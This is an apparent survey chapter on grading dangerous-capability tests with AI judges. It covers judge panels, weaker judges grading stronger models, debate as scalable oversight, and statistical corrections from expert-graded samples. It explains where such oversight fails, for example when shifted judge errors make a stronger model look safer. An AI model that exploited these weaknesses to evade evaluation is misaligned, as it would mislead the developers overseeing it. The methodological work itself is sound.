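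Letting the strictest judges overrule the rest can help if judges are too agreeable. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, the panel still missed most of the invalid feedback, and the team needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

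In a dangerous-capability test, the strictest judge gives the lowest score, which makes the tested model look less capable. A developer that wants to avoid missing a danger should therefore use the highest score and accept more false alarms. The panel also needs a rule for missing votes. In the programming study, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, which raised the majority vote's largest error from 4.8% to 14.8%. Judges that refuse to read hazardous answers could cause the same problem.

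**Escalation to experts** corrects split votes but not unanimous mistakes. In the worked example, shared errors make unanimous verdicts less reliable than split ones, so experts would do slightly better to read the same number of answers at random, which would leave 9.6% of the verdicts wrong. Disagreement was a better guide to errors in Kohli's panel, where verdicts with any disagreement were wrong 36.9% of the time, four times as often as unanimous ones. But the judges disagreed on 68% of the items, so experts would have had to read most of the test.

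An evaluator with less expert time could send experts only the outputs with the closest votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with the result of a separate checking procedure. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes. When at least five judges agreed, replacing one vote could not change the outcome.

Sending uncertain cases to another AI judge is cheaper but achieves less. When Rao and Callison-Burch let Jev keep its confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the three judges, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, with the most favourable cut-off. On students' chemistry answers, it did slightly worse than that judge. The second judge never saw Jev's confident mistakes, and would have repeated most of them anyway.

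### Where a panel helps

A panel helps when an evaluator doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge usually matched or beat the panel, but identifying that judge required the correct labels. The panel beat the average judge by 4.5 points on the main dataset. Small panels provide much of the benefit. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had 35% to 37% less bias than single judges on sentiment and toxicity, and adding the second judge produced the largest improvement.

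Mixed panels also dilute a judge's preference for models from its own family. If one of six equally weighted judges gives its relatives 6 extra points, their panel average rises by only 1 point. If every tested family had one judge on the panel and all judges favoured their relatives equally, the effect would cancel out in the ranking, but a family without a judge would be at a disadvantage. Evaluators can exclude each model's relatives from its panel, but then different panels grade different models, and a model may score higher because its strictest judge was excluded.

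Averaging judges' scores works well when the judges differ mainly in strictness and a detailed rubric supplies the facts. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores that judges from three developers gave to reports on hacked computers. The GPT judge gave the lowest scores, but every judge ranked the tested models in the same order. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a security expert, and 98% were within one point of the expert's.

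Disagreement among judges helps identify contested answers. Judges in *FUSE* agreed much less about harm than about defence, which suggests that a mixed panel would flag many hazardous answers for review. A split vote alone doesn't show whether one judge has information that the others lack, the rubric is ambiguous, or the question has no settled answer. An expert who reads the judges' reasons can often tell which, then correct the grade, reword the criterion or record that specialists would disagree.

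## Can a weaker judge grade a stronger model?

An evaluator often has to use a judge weaker than the model being graded. When a developer tests its newest model before release, that model may be the most capable one available, so every judge except the model itself is weaker. Some evaluators choose a weaker judge on purpose. It costs less, and it may be more independent, since Goel and colleagues found that the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes. Keeping an old judge also makes results comparable over time. The main judge in *FUSE*, a small model from 2024, graded models released as late as August 2026. An evaluator who switches to a newer judge has to regrade the old answers, or a change in the scores may come only from the change of judge.

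Chehbouni and colleagues identify four assumptions that researchers use to justify AI judges: the judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, handle large volumes, and do it cheaply. A weaker judge can grade many answers cheaply, but whether it is capable enough depends on how hard the answers are to check.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual defence of a weaker judge is that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,081, but they can quickly confirm that 23 × 47 works. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions a program can check quickly NP. Most believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

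The argument works for multiplication because the answer contains everything the checker needs, and checking is simpler than searching. A long plan often has neither feature. Its author can keep to one approach known to work, while the checker has to follow whichever approach the author chose and notice any missing steps.

Small errors in checking also add up. Suppose a judge assesses each step of a 20-step plan correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It has a 95% chance of catching a single faulty step, but it approves all 20 steps of a sound plan only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A judge that fails any plan with a doubtful step would therefore reject most sound plans, which makes a dangerous model look safe. A judge that passes whatever it doesn't understand would approve flawed plans, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

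Chen, Wei and colleagues found that, on questions with known solutions, models that were better at producing answers also tended to be better at checking them. Checking could still be easier than producing for every model they tested, but an evaluator who picks a weaker model should expect it to be a worse judge.

### Which parts of a hazardous answer can a weaker judge check?

A single answer in a dangerous-capability test may mix claims that are easy to check with others that nobody could settle by reading.

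| Part of the answer | Harmless example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| A published fact | Water boils at about 90°C at an altitude of 3,000 metres | A reliable source |
| A calculation | Scaling up a recipe from 4 people to 50 | The inputs and a calculator |
| A protocol that relies on unwritten skill | Folding macaron batter until the texture is right | Experience of how it goes wrong |
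| A design with no precedent | A cake made from a flour nobody has baked with | A trial, or a theory good enough to replace one |

When a judge checks published facts, access to a source can matter more than general ability. A weaker judge with a search tool could catch an error that a stronger judge without one would miss.

A weaker judge can also check calculations, as long as the answer shows its working. A judge with a calculator could catch many of the wrong quantities that experts found in Mythos 5.1's answers. The guessed figures are harder to check because there is no working to redo, so the judge has to know roughly what the figure should be.

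Checking loses its advantage when a task depends on unwritten skill, because the evidence isn't in the text. Two macaron recipes can both tell the cook to fold the batter "until it flows slowly", and one may fail because its author has never seen how quickly the batter becomes too thin. A pastry chef might suspect this from the order of the steps. A language model has only read what chefs wrote down, which seldom includes what their hands do. The same recipe may also succeed or fail depending on who is cooking.

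A new design is even harder to grade, because the judge has to predict what would happen if someone built it. That takes much the same knowledge as designing it, and possibly more if the designer could run trials.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known kinds of weapons, so experts can write down much of what a correct answer should contain, though not the practical skill. Its CB-2 threshold concerns new kinds, where a weaker judge has the least information to judge by.

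### Judges that don't know the answer

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer when style doesn't help. The judges it covers include prompted models, models with extra training in judging, and groups of models. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, the test has 350 difficult pairs of answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The labels show which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer, and each judge sees every pair in both orders.

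GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, especially when it had to find an error in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, were right 59% to 64% of the time. All of these models are now old, so the scores are no guide to current judges. But a hazardous protocol can also fail because of one bad step in the middle of an otherwise convincing text.

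*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models took the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, while the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the models' work, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Without the official answers, a judge that knows the law no better than these models has little chance of matching an examiner.

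In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps a judge. People labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to accounting questions. A judge could have high overall agreement with these labels and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving it a correct answer written by a person largely made up for the missing knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with the human labels better when given high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

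A weaker judge with a good reference can beat a stronger judge with a poor one, but its grades then depend on the reference being right. Suppose an answer key for 100 questions contains ten mistakes, and the judge always follows the key. Model A makes the same ten mistakes and no others, so it scores 100 although only 90 of its answers are right. Model B gets 95 questions right, including the ten that the key has wrong, so it scores 85.

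Errors in the answer key are a particular danger when the tested model knows more than the people or models that wrote the key. The model loses a point whenever it answers correctly and the key is wrong, so a more capable model may score lower than a less capable one. If a language model wrote the key, the models most like it will also have an advantage. An evaluator can find some of these errors by asking an expert to review questions on which several strong models agree with one another but not with the key.

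### Can debate help a weaker judge?

Researchers in "scalable oversight" study how to supervise AI systems when nobody can write a reference answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the problem as correctly rewarding the intended behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Ideally, each debater points out the flaws in the other's case, so the judge only has to follow the dispute.

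*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. When the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task.

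Debate compared less favourably with a judge working alone. It helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on tasks such as maths and programming, where the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters. Stronger debaters made the judge modestly more accurate.

All the judges in that study are now obsolete, but the distinction is still useful for hazard tests. A debater who can quote a published fact or point to a faulty calculation gives the judge something to check. But if two debaters disagree about whether a cell culture would survive a certain step, the judge may be unable to tell who is right and may choose whoever sounds more confident. Debate would also produce more hazardous text, since one side has to explain why a dangerous plan would work and the other may correct the plan.

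### When experts are also unsure

Experts have to judge research proposals, like new attack plans, before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

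Baig and colleagues found that researchers' initial preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs in which a researcher with this level of confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would make the same choice as that researcher 77% of the time.

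Transcripts of the discussions help explain the low starting point. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or knowledge can fix those problems. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and another 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. An expert-written reference would settle the last two kinds of disagreement only by adopting one expert's opinion.

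Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Claude Fable 5's score could also be luck, because guessing on 92 pairs would normally score as high as about 60%, and if all 19 models guessed independently, there would be a 38% chance that at least one exceeded that. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the scores less certain.

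Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. Newer models haven't clearly done better, though. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Most of the judges were newer than Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, so being weaker than the author can't explain their poor results. The team's method of selecting proposals may partly explain those results. Opus 4.6 also graded the proposals and filtered out those it considered weak, so the remaining pairs may differ mainly in ways that language models find hard to see. That would make them harder for AI judges than unfiltered pairs.

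Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of a pair changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

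A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web, and the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. This is a fair criticism of *TASTE* as a measure of models' best performance, but many expert graders in hazard tests work under similar pressure.

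### Why other studies of research ideas look better

Other AI judges have come much closer to human performance. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the AI judge closest to human reviewers ordered 80.5% of pairs of proposals the same way as a human panel, compared with 83.1% for individual reviewers. It was less reliable at the extremes, identifying the panel's favourite proposal 55% of the time and its least favourite 60% of the time, compared with 70% and 75% for human reviewers. The extremes matter most in a hazard test, because a developer needs to find the most dangerous answer.

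The same study found that a judge could give scores close to the panel's average but rank the proposals differently. The AI judges' scores were closest to people's on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility. *InsightPro*'s judges had a similar difficulty with soundness.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Alien Space of Science*. They searched for unusual but plausible combinations of ideas from 16,068 papers on language models, then had experts and an AI judge assess the resulting proposals without knowing which method had produced them. On ten pairs, the judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other.

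Ten pairs are far too few to outweigh *TASTE*, but the result is possible because a judge whose choices contain less random error can match experts more often than they match each other. If each expert picks the better idea 75% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with each expert on 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70%.

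A judge could also agree closely with experts because it shares their biases, such as a preference for fashionable methods. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when the labelers were very uncertain.

### Using results in place of expert opinion

Later events can supply a reference that nobody could have written in advance. *TasteVal* (2026) scored experiment designs by their results, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. This doesn't contradict the results on *TASTE*, because designing an experiment is a different task from choosing between two proposals. But it shows that a test based on experts' preferences can miss ability that a test based on results would find.

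Citations are another source of feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge that used them to learn which research ideas were likely to have more impact. It also worked on later papers and on fields outside its training data. Its advantage remained when the compared papers had similar topics, publication dates, authors and institutions, so it wasn't just recognising famous laboratories. However, citations measure a paper's influence, so they don't show whether it is correct.

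Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their method could predict future papers. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations of ideas. This selection included combinations that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best figure was only 3.24 times chance.

Hazard evaluators can rarely get this kind of evidence, but they could test whether a judge predicts the results of harmless experiments that require similar skills. If the judge fails this test, evaluators have no good reason to trust it on hazardous experiments. Passing would be encouraging, but the harmless experiments may not include the step that makes the hazardous work difficult.

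Another possibility is to use the views of people who have more information than the judge. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. They took provisional labels from reviewers and had experts judge 327 proposals from the text alone. Comparing the two sets of labels can show how much even experts miss when they read only the proposal.

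### When can someone write the reference?

A reference answer can make up for most of the difference in ability between a weaker judge and a stronger model if experts determined the correct answer before the test. For example, a weaker judge can grade answers to OpenAI's troubleshooting questions even if it could not have found the planted errors on its own.

The reference helps less when a stronger model finds a valid solution that the experts didn't list, because a weaker judge may struggle to recognise that it works. The evaluator can at least let the judge respond "cannot tell" when an answer departs from the reference, and send those cases to an expert. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and the evaluator won't know which grades were guesses.

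For a new plan, experts can often write a partial reference containing the published facts, the correct calculations and the problems that any workable plan would have to solve. A weaker judge can check those parts, but a plan can get each of them right and still fail because two steps don't work together, so an expert has to assess the whole plan. A judge no more accurate than the tested model can at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

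Even experts sometimes can't tell whether a new design would work without building it. Any reference answer they write is then a prediction, and a stronger model may have good reasons to disagree with it. The evaluator should record the model's answer as ungraded in such cases, because a low score would count as evidence that the model is harmless even though the graders couldn't tell whether its answer was right.

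## What can a small expert-graded sample prove about the rest?

When experts can't grade every answer, evaluators can have them grade a few dozen, compare those grades with the AI judge's, and use the differences to correct the judge's results for the whole test. This works if the sampled answers are typical of the rest and the judge makes the same kinds of error in each group. Both conditions are hard to meet in dangerous-capability tests.

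### Drawing and blinding the sample

The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the answers that the judge graded. Comparing the judge's average score on the sample with its average on all the answers can reveal an atypical sample. In *FUSE*, experts also graded 50 of the harm-test answers. The judge's scores for those 50 averaged 60.4, but its scores for every tested model averaged at least 69 over all the model's scored answers. The 50 answers were therefore probably not a simple random draw, and an average correction calculated from them may not suit the full set.

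Answers to the same question tend to share faults, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Suppose experts grade 50 answers, five to each of ten questions, and grades within a question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of judges on a panel, those 50 answers provide about as much information as 17 answers to different questions.

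The questions are also a sample. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error, but developers usually need it because attackers won't restrict themselves to the test's questions.

Each expert should get the question, the answer and the rubric, but not the tested model's name, the judge's score or the other experts' scores. The experts and the judge also have to read the same text. *FUSE* found that seven of the defence transcripts in its sample had been cut short, so it restored them from the raw logs and rescored them.

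### Two ways to correct the judge

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to baking questions and the judge passes 400 of them, or 40%. Experts grade a random 70 of the answers, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Experts fail | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 28 | 42 | 70 |

**Prediction-powered inference** adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between the experts and the judge:

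corrected mean = judge's mean over all answers + mean of (expert − judge) over the sample

The experts passed 20 of the 70 answers and the judge passed 28, so the adjustment is (20 − 28)/70, or −11.4 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 40% pass rate gives a corrected rate of 28.6%. The same formula works for scores out of 100. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In every application in the paper, intervals that treated a model's predictions as the truth missed the correct value.

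A later version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, and a well-chosen one makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the experts' grades alone. But evaluators usually have to choose the weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that with very few labels and a judge that correlates weakly with the experts, the estimate can be worse than one that ignores the judge.

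**The Rogan-Gladen correction**, which comes from medical screening, uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 18/20 = 0.9. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails, here 40/50 = 0.8. The judge's pass rate is a mixture of correct answers it passes and wrong answers it also passes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

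Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

Both methods give the experts' pass rate of 20/70 because the judge happened to pass 40% of the sample too. The methods differ in precision.

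| Method | Estimated pass rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| Experts' 70 grades alone | 29% | 18% to 39% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29% | 19% to 38% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight (0.55) | 29% | 20% to 37% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 29% | 14% to 43% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong number. Prediction-powered inference gives a slightly narrower interval than the experts alone, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a wider one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula used here for the Rogan-Gladen interval because it accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates.

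Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way in this example would take about 560 expert grades, split equally between correct and wrong answers, even with unlimited judge grades. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in that case is zero, and the interval loses its lower half because a rate can't be negative.

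The Rogan-Gladen correction can still be useful when the expert-graded sample has a different mix of correct and wrong answers from the test. Suppose experts had instead graded 100 answers from an older test, 50 of them correct. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have passed 55 of the 100, so prediction-powered inference would subtract only 5 points and give 35%, which is too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 29%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the sample and the test.

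### When a stronger model changes the judge's errors

Suppose the developer then tests a stronger model, and the judge again passes 40% of its answers. The new model often solves problems in ways the judge doesn't recognise, so the judge passes only 60% of its correct answers. Specificity is still 0.8. The true pass rate is therefore (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or 50%.

A developer who reused the old error rates would report 29%, the same as for the weaker model, and miss the whole improvement. The old interval of 14% to 43% doesn't include the correct value, because confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for changes in the judge's error rates. In a hazard test, this mistake makes the stronger model look safer than it is.

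Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in real data. Two AI judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to test questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The table shows the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

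| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge alone ranked the better model lower, and using one shared set of error rates more than doubled the size of the mistake. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly, but it overstated the better model's lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

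The Rogan-Gladen correction did so badly because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the numerator into an error of about 11 points in the result.

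Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing error rates, but a small difference in J doesn't guarantee that sharing them is safe. In maths, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Judges can lose accuracy on newer models' answers even when the questions are of the same kind. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair of answers to competition-style maths problems. The training answers came from weaker, mostly older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

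Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points better at grading them, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the loss. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. New questions reduced accuracy too, in 17 of 18 comparisons and by up to 10.2 points. Most hazard evaluators prompt a ready-made judge instead of training one, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But an evaluator who revises a prompt or rubric while reading an old model's answers may also fit it to that model's mistakes.

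The BioTAQ validation used answers from Mistral-7B, whose mistakes are probably more basic than a frontier model's. A judge that grades those answers well may still miss subtler errors. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their judges against experts in the field before using them.

### Answers that experts leave out

The corrections treat the experts' grades as the truth, so they cover only the answers that experts could grade. Suppose the evaluator had drawn 80 baking answers and the experts had left ten ungraded because they couldn't tell whether the recipe would work. Reporting 20 passes out of 70 assumes that those ten would have passed at the same rate as the rest. The true rate in the sample would be 20/80, or 25%, if all ten were wrong, and 30/80, or 37.5%, if all ten were correct. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

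The answers that experts leave ungraded are probably the most novel ones, where the judge has the least basis for a grade and a strong model is most likely to show an unexpected ability. The evaluator should therefore report how many answers went ungraded and give the results under both extreme assumptions about their grades, rather than quietly replacing them with easier answers.

Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When only one expert grades each answer, as in RAND's TwistDNA test, an evaluator can't tell whether experts would agree, so a difference between the judge's grade and the expert's could come from either.

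### Experts who see the judge's score

Showing experts the judge's score can pull their grades towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled transcripts with and without a language model's suggestions. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some suggestions may have pointed out things the experts had missed, but the labels they made with the model's help were not an independent check on it.

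*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Scoring the model against the labels these people gave raised its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

In the baking example, the judge and the experts disagree on 12 answers. If the experts had seen the judge's verdicts and adopted them in half of each kind of disagreement, they would have passed 24 answers instead of 20. The judge's apparent agreement with them would have risen from 83% to 91%, and the corrected pass rate from 29% to 34%. The resulting data would not show that the judge had influenced the experts.

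Asking experts to confirm or change the judge's verdict seems efficient, but seeing the verdict first can bias their grades. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations for films and products, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so anchored people towards it. Experts can still read the judge's reasons, which sometimes reveal something the expert missed, after they have recorded their own grades. Evaluators should keep both the original and any revised grade, and use the original to measure the judge's accuracy.

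### Rare and severe answers

A sample of 50 answers can give a rough average but is little help in assessing the few answers that matter most in a hazard test. If experts find no severe answers among the 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, or 58 answers in a test of 1,000. If 1% of answers are severe, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none, and it takes a sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

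Showing that the judge catches severe answers is harder still. Suppose the sample contains three severe answers and the judge catches all of them. A judge that catches only 37% of severe answers would do that about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the judge catches at least 80%, experts would need a sample with 14 severe answers, and the judge would have to catch them all. If 1% of answers are severe, experts would have to read about 1,400 randomly chosen answers to find 14.

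The Rogan-Gladen correction can't make up for the missing cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that monitor agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an estimated defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

The formula can also give impossible rates when there are too few labels of one kind. The study of AI recommendations estimated specificity for its film data from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

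Even a good judge has trouble estimating the rate of events that are rarer than its false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs of comments in scientific peer reviews. On a hand-labelled set, the judge's sensitivity was 61/70, or 0.87, and its specificity was 91/94, or 0.97. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming they held for all of them. Even if no pairs were similar, the judge would flag about 3.2% of them, so the study sets the corrected rate to zero when the judge flags fewer than that. If a judge with the same error rates graded a hazard test, a true rate of 1% would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

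Experts can find severe answers more efficiently by reading every answer the judge scores as most dangerous. This shows how many of those answers are in fact dangerous, but not how many dangerous answers the judge missed. To estimate that, experts also need to grade a random sample of the answers the judge scored as harmless.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the expert labels

An accurate correction still saves little expert time if the judge is weak. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, even the best unbiased correction can't cut the number of expert labels by more than half. If experts alone would need to grade 200 answers to reach a given precision, they would still need to grade at least 100 with the judge's help.

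The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that the greatest possible saving depends on the correlation, r, between the judge's pass-or-fail grades and the experts':

fewest expert labels needed = (1 − r²) × labels needed without the judge

This limit holds however many answers the judge grades. They also show that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's accuracy. In the baking example, r² is 0.42, so 58 expert labels combined with the judge's grades give at most the precision of 100 expert labels alone. The theorem doesn't apply to this judge, because it agrees with experts on 83% of answers and the tested model is right on only 29%, but the judge still saves less than half of the expert labels.

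A judge can agree with experts often and still be useless. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the model's answers at random without reading them. The judge's average is exactly right, and it agrees with the experts on 82% of the answers. But its grades are uncorrelated with theirs, so using it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

More realistic judges often save much less than half of the labels. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the judge grades both correct and wrong answers with 80% accuracy, r² is 0.26 and the judge saves about a quarter of the labels.

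The same limit applies to hard tests that a model mostly fails, because swapping "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the mathematics. If the model fails 90% of a test and the judge agrees with experts on 85% of the model's answers, the judge can reduce the expert grading needed by at most half. A developer may face this limit when dangerous successes are still rare.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

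- Experts and judge give pass-or-fail grades.
- Experts grade a random sample of the answers.
- The correction uses only the grades, not the content of the questions or answers.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that the judge's accuracy and the model's are comparable.

Dorner and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. If the judge can give a probability instead of a firm verdict, the same limit holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum saving rises from a half to three quarters. Larger savings are also possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

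They also calculated the possible savings on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot test. With pass-or-fail grades, the saving was less than half, and often far less, unless a leading model was judging a much weaker one. All of those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are current.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests, dividing the answers into groups and correcting each group separately usually failed to avoid the limit, rarely saving more than half the labels compared with expert grading of the same groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of answer. Reliable outside information about those rates could in principle save more labels than the theorem allows, provided it is true of the new model, because the theorem assumes that the evaluator has no such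 information.

Lee and colleagues examined when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than spending the same expert time on direct grading. For the correction to be more precise, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. They tested seven judges using human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another chatbot test, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough, so the task can matter more than the strength of the judge.

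### A sound sampling plan

The sample should be fresh answers from the newest model, produced under the same conditions as the full test. If the tested model had search tools or reduced safeguards, the sampled answers should come from that version.

Experts should grade extra answers near the pass mark, where a small error by the judge changes the verdict. The evaluator then has to weight the grades so that these answers aren't overcounted. Suppose the judge scores 100 of 1,000 answers near the pass mark, and experts grade 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. Each grade near the pass mark then counts as two answers, and each of the others counts as 18. The experts still need to grade some of the 900, because a dangerous answer that the judge badly underrated would be among them.

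Several experts should grade blind, but they don't all have to grade every answer. Three experts who can each grade 60 answers could all grade the same 60. Or they could all grade the same 30 and split another 90 between them, which covers 120 answers and still shows how much they disagree. The answers they all grade should include some near the pass mark, where they are most likely to disagree.

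The evaluator has to repeat the check whenever the judge or the tested model changes. If only the judge, its prompt or its rubric changes, the evaluator doesn't need new expert grades because, as Fiedler points out, the new judge can regrade the answers that experts have already graded. But if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the judge does well on those answers, they stop being a fair test, so the evaluator should keep some of the expert grades unused until the end.

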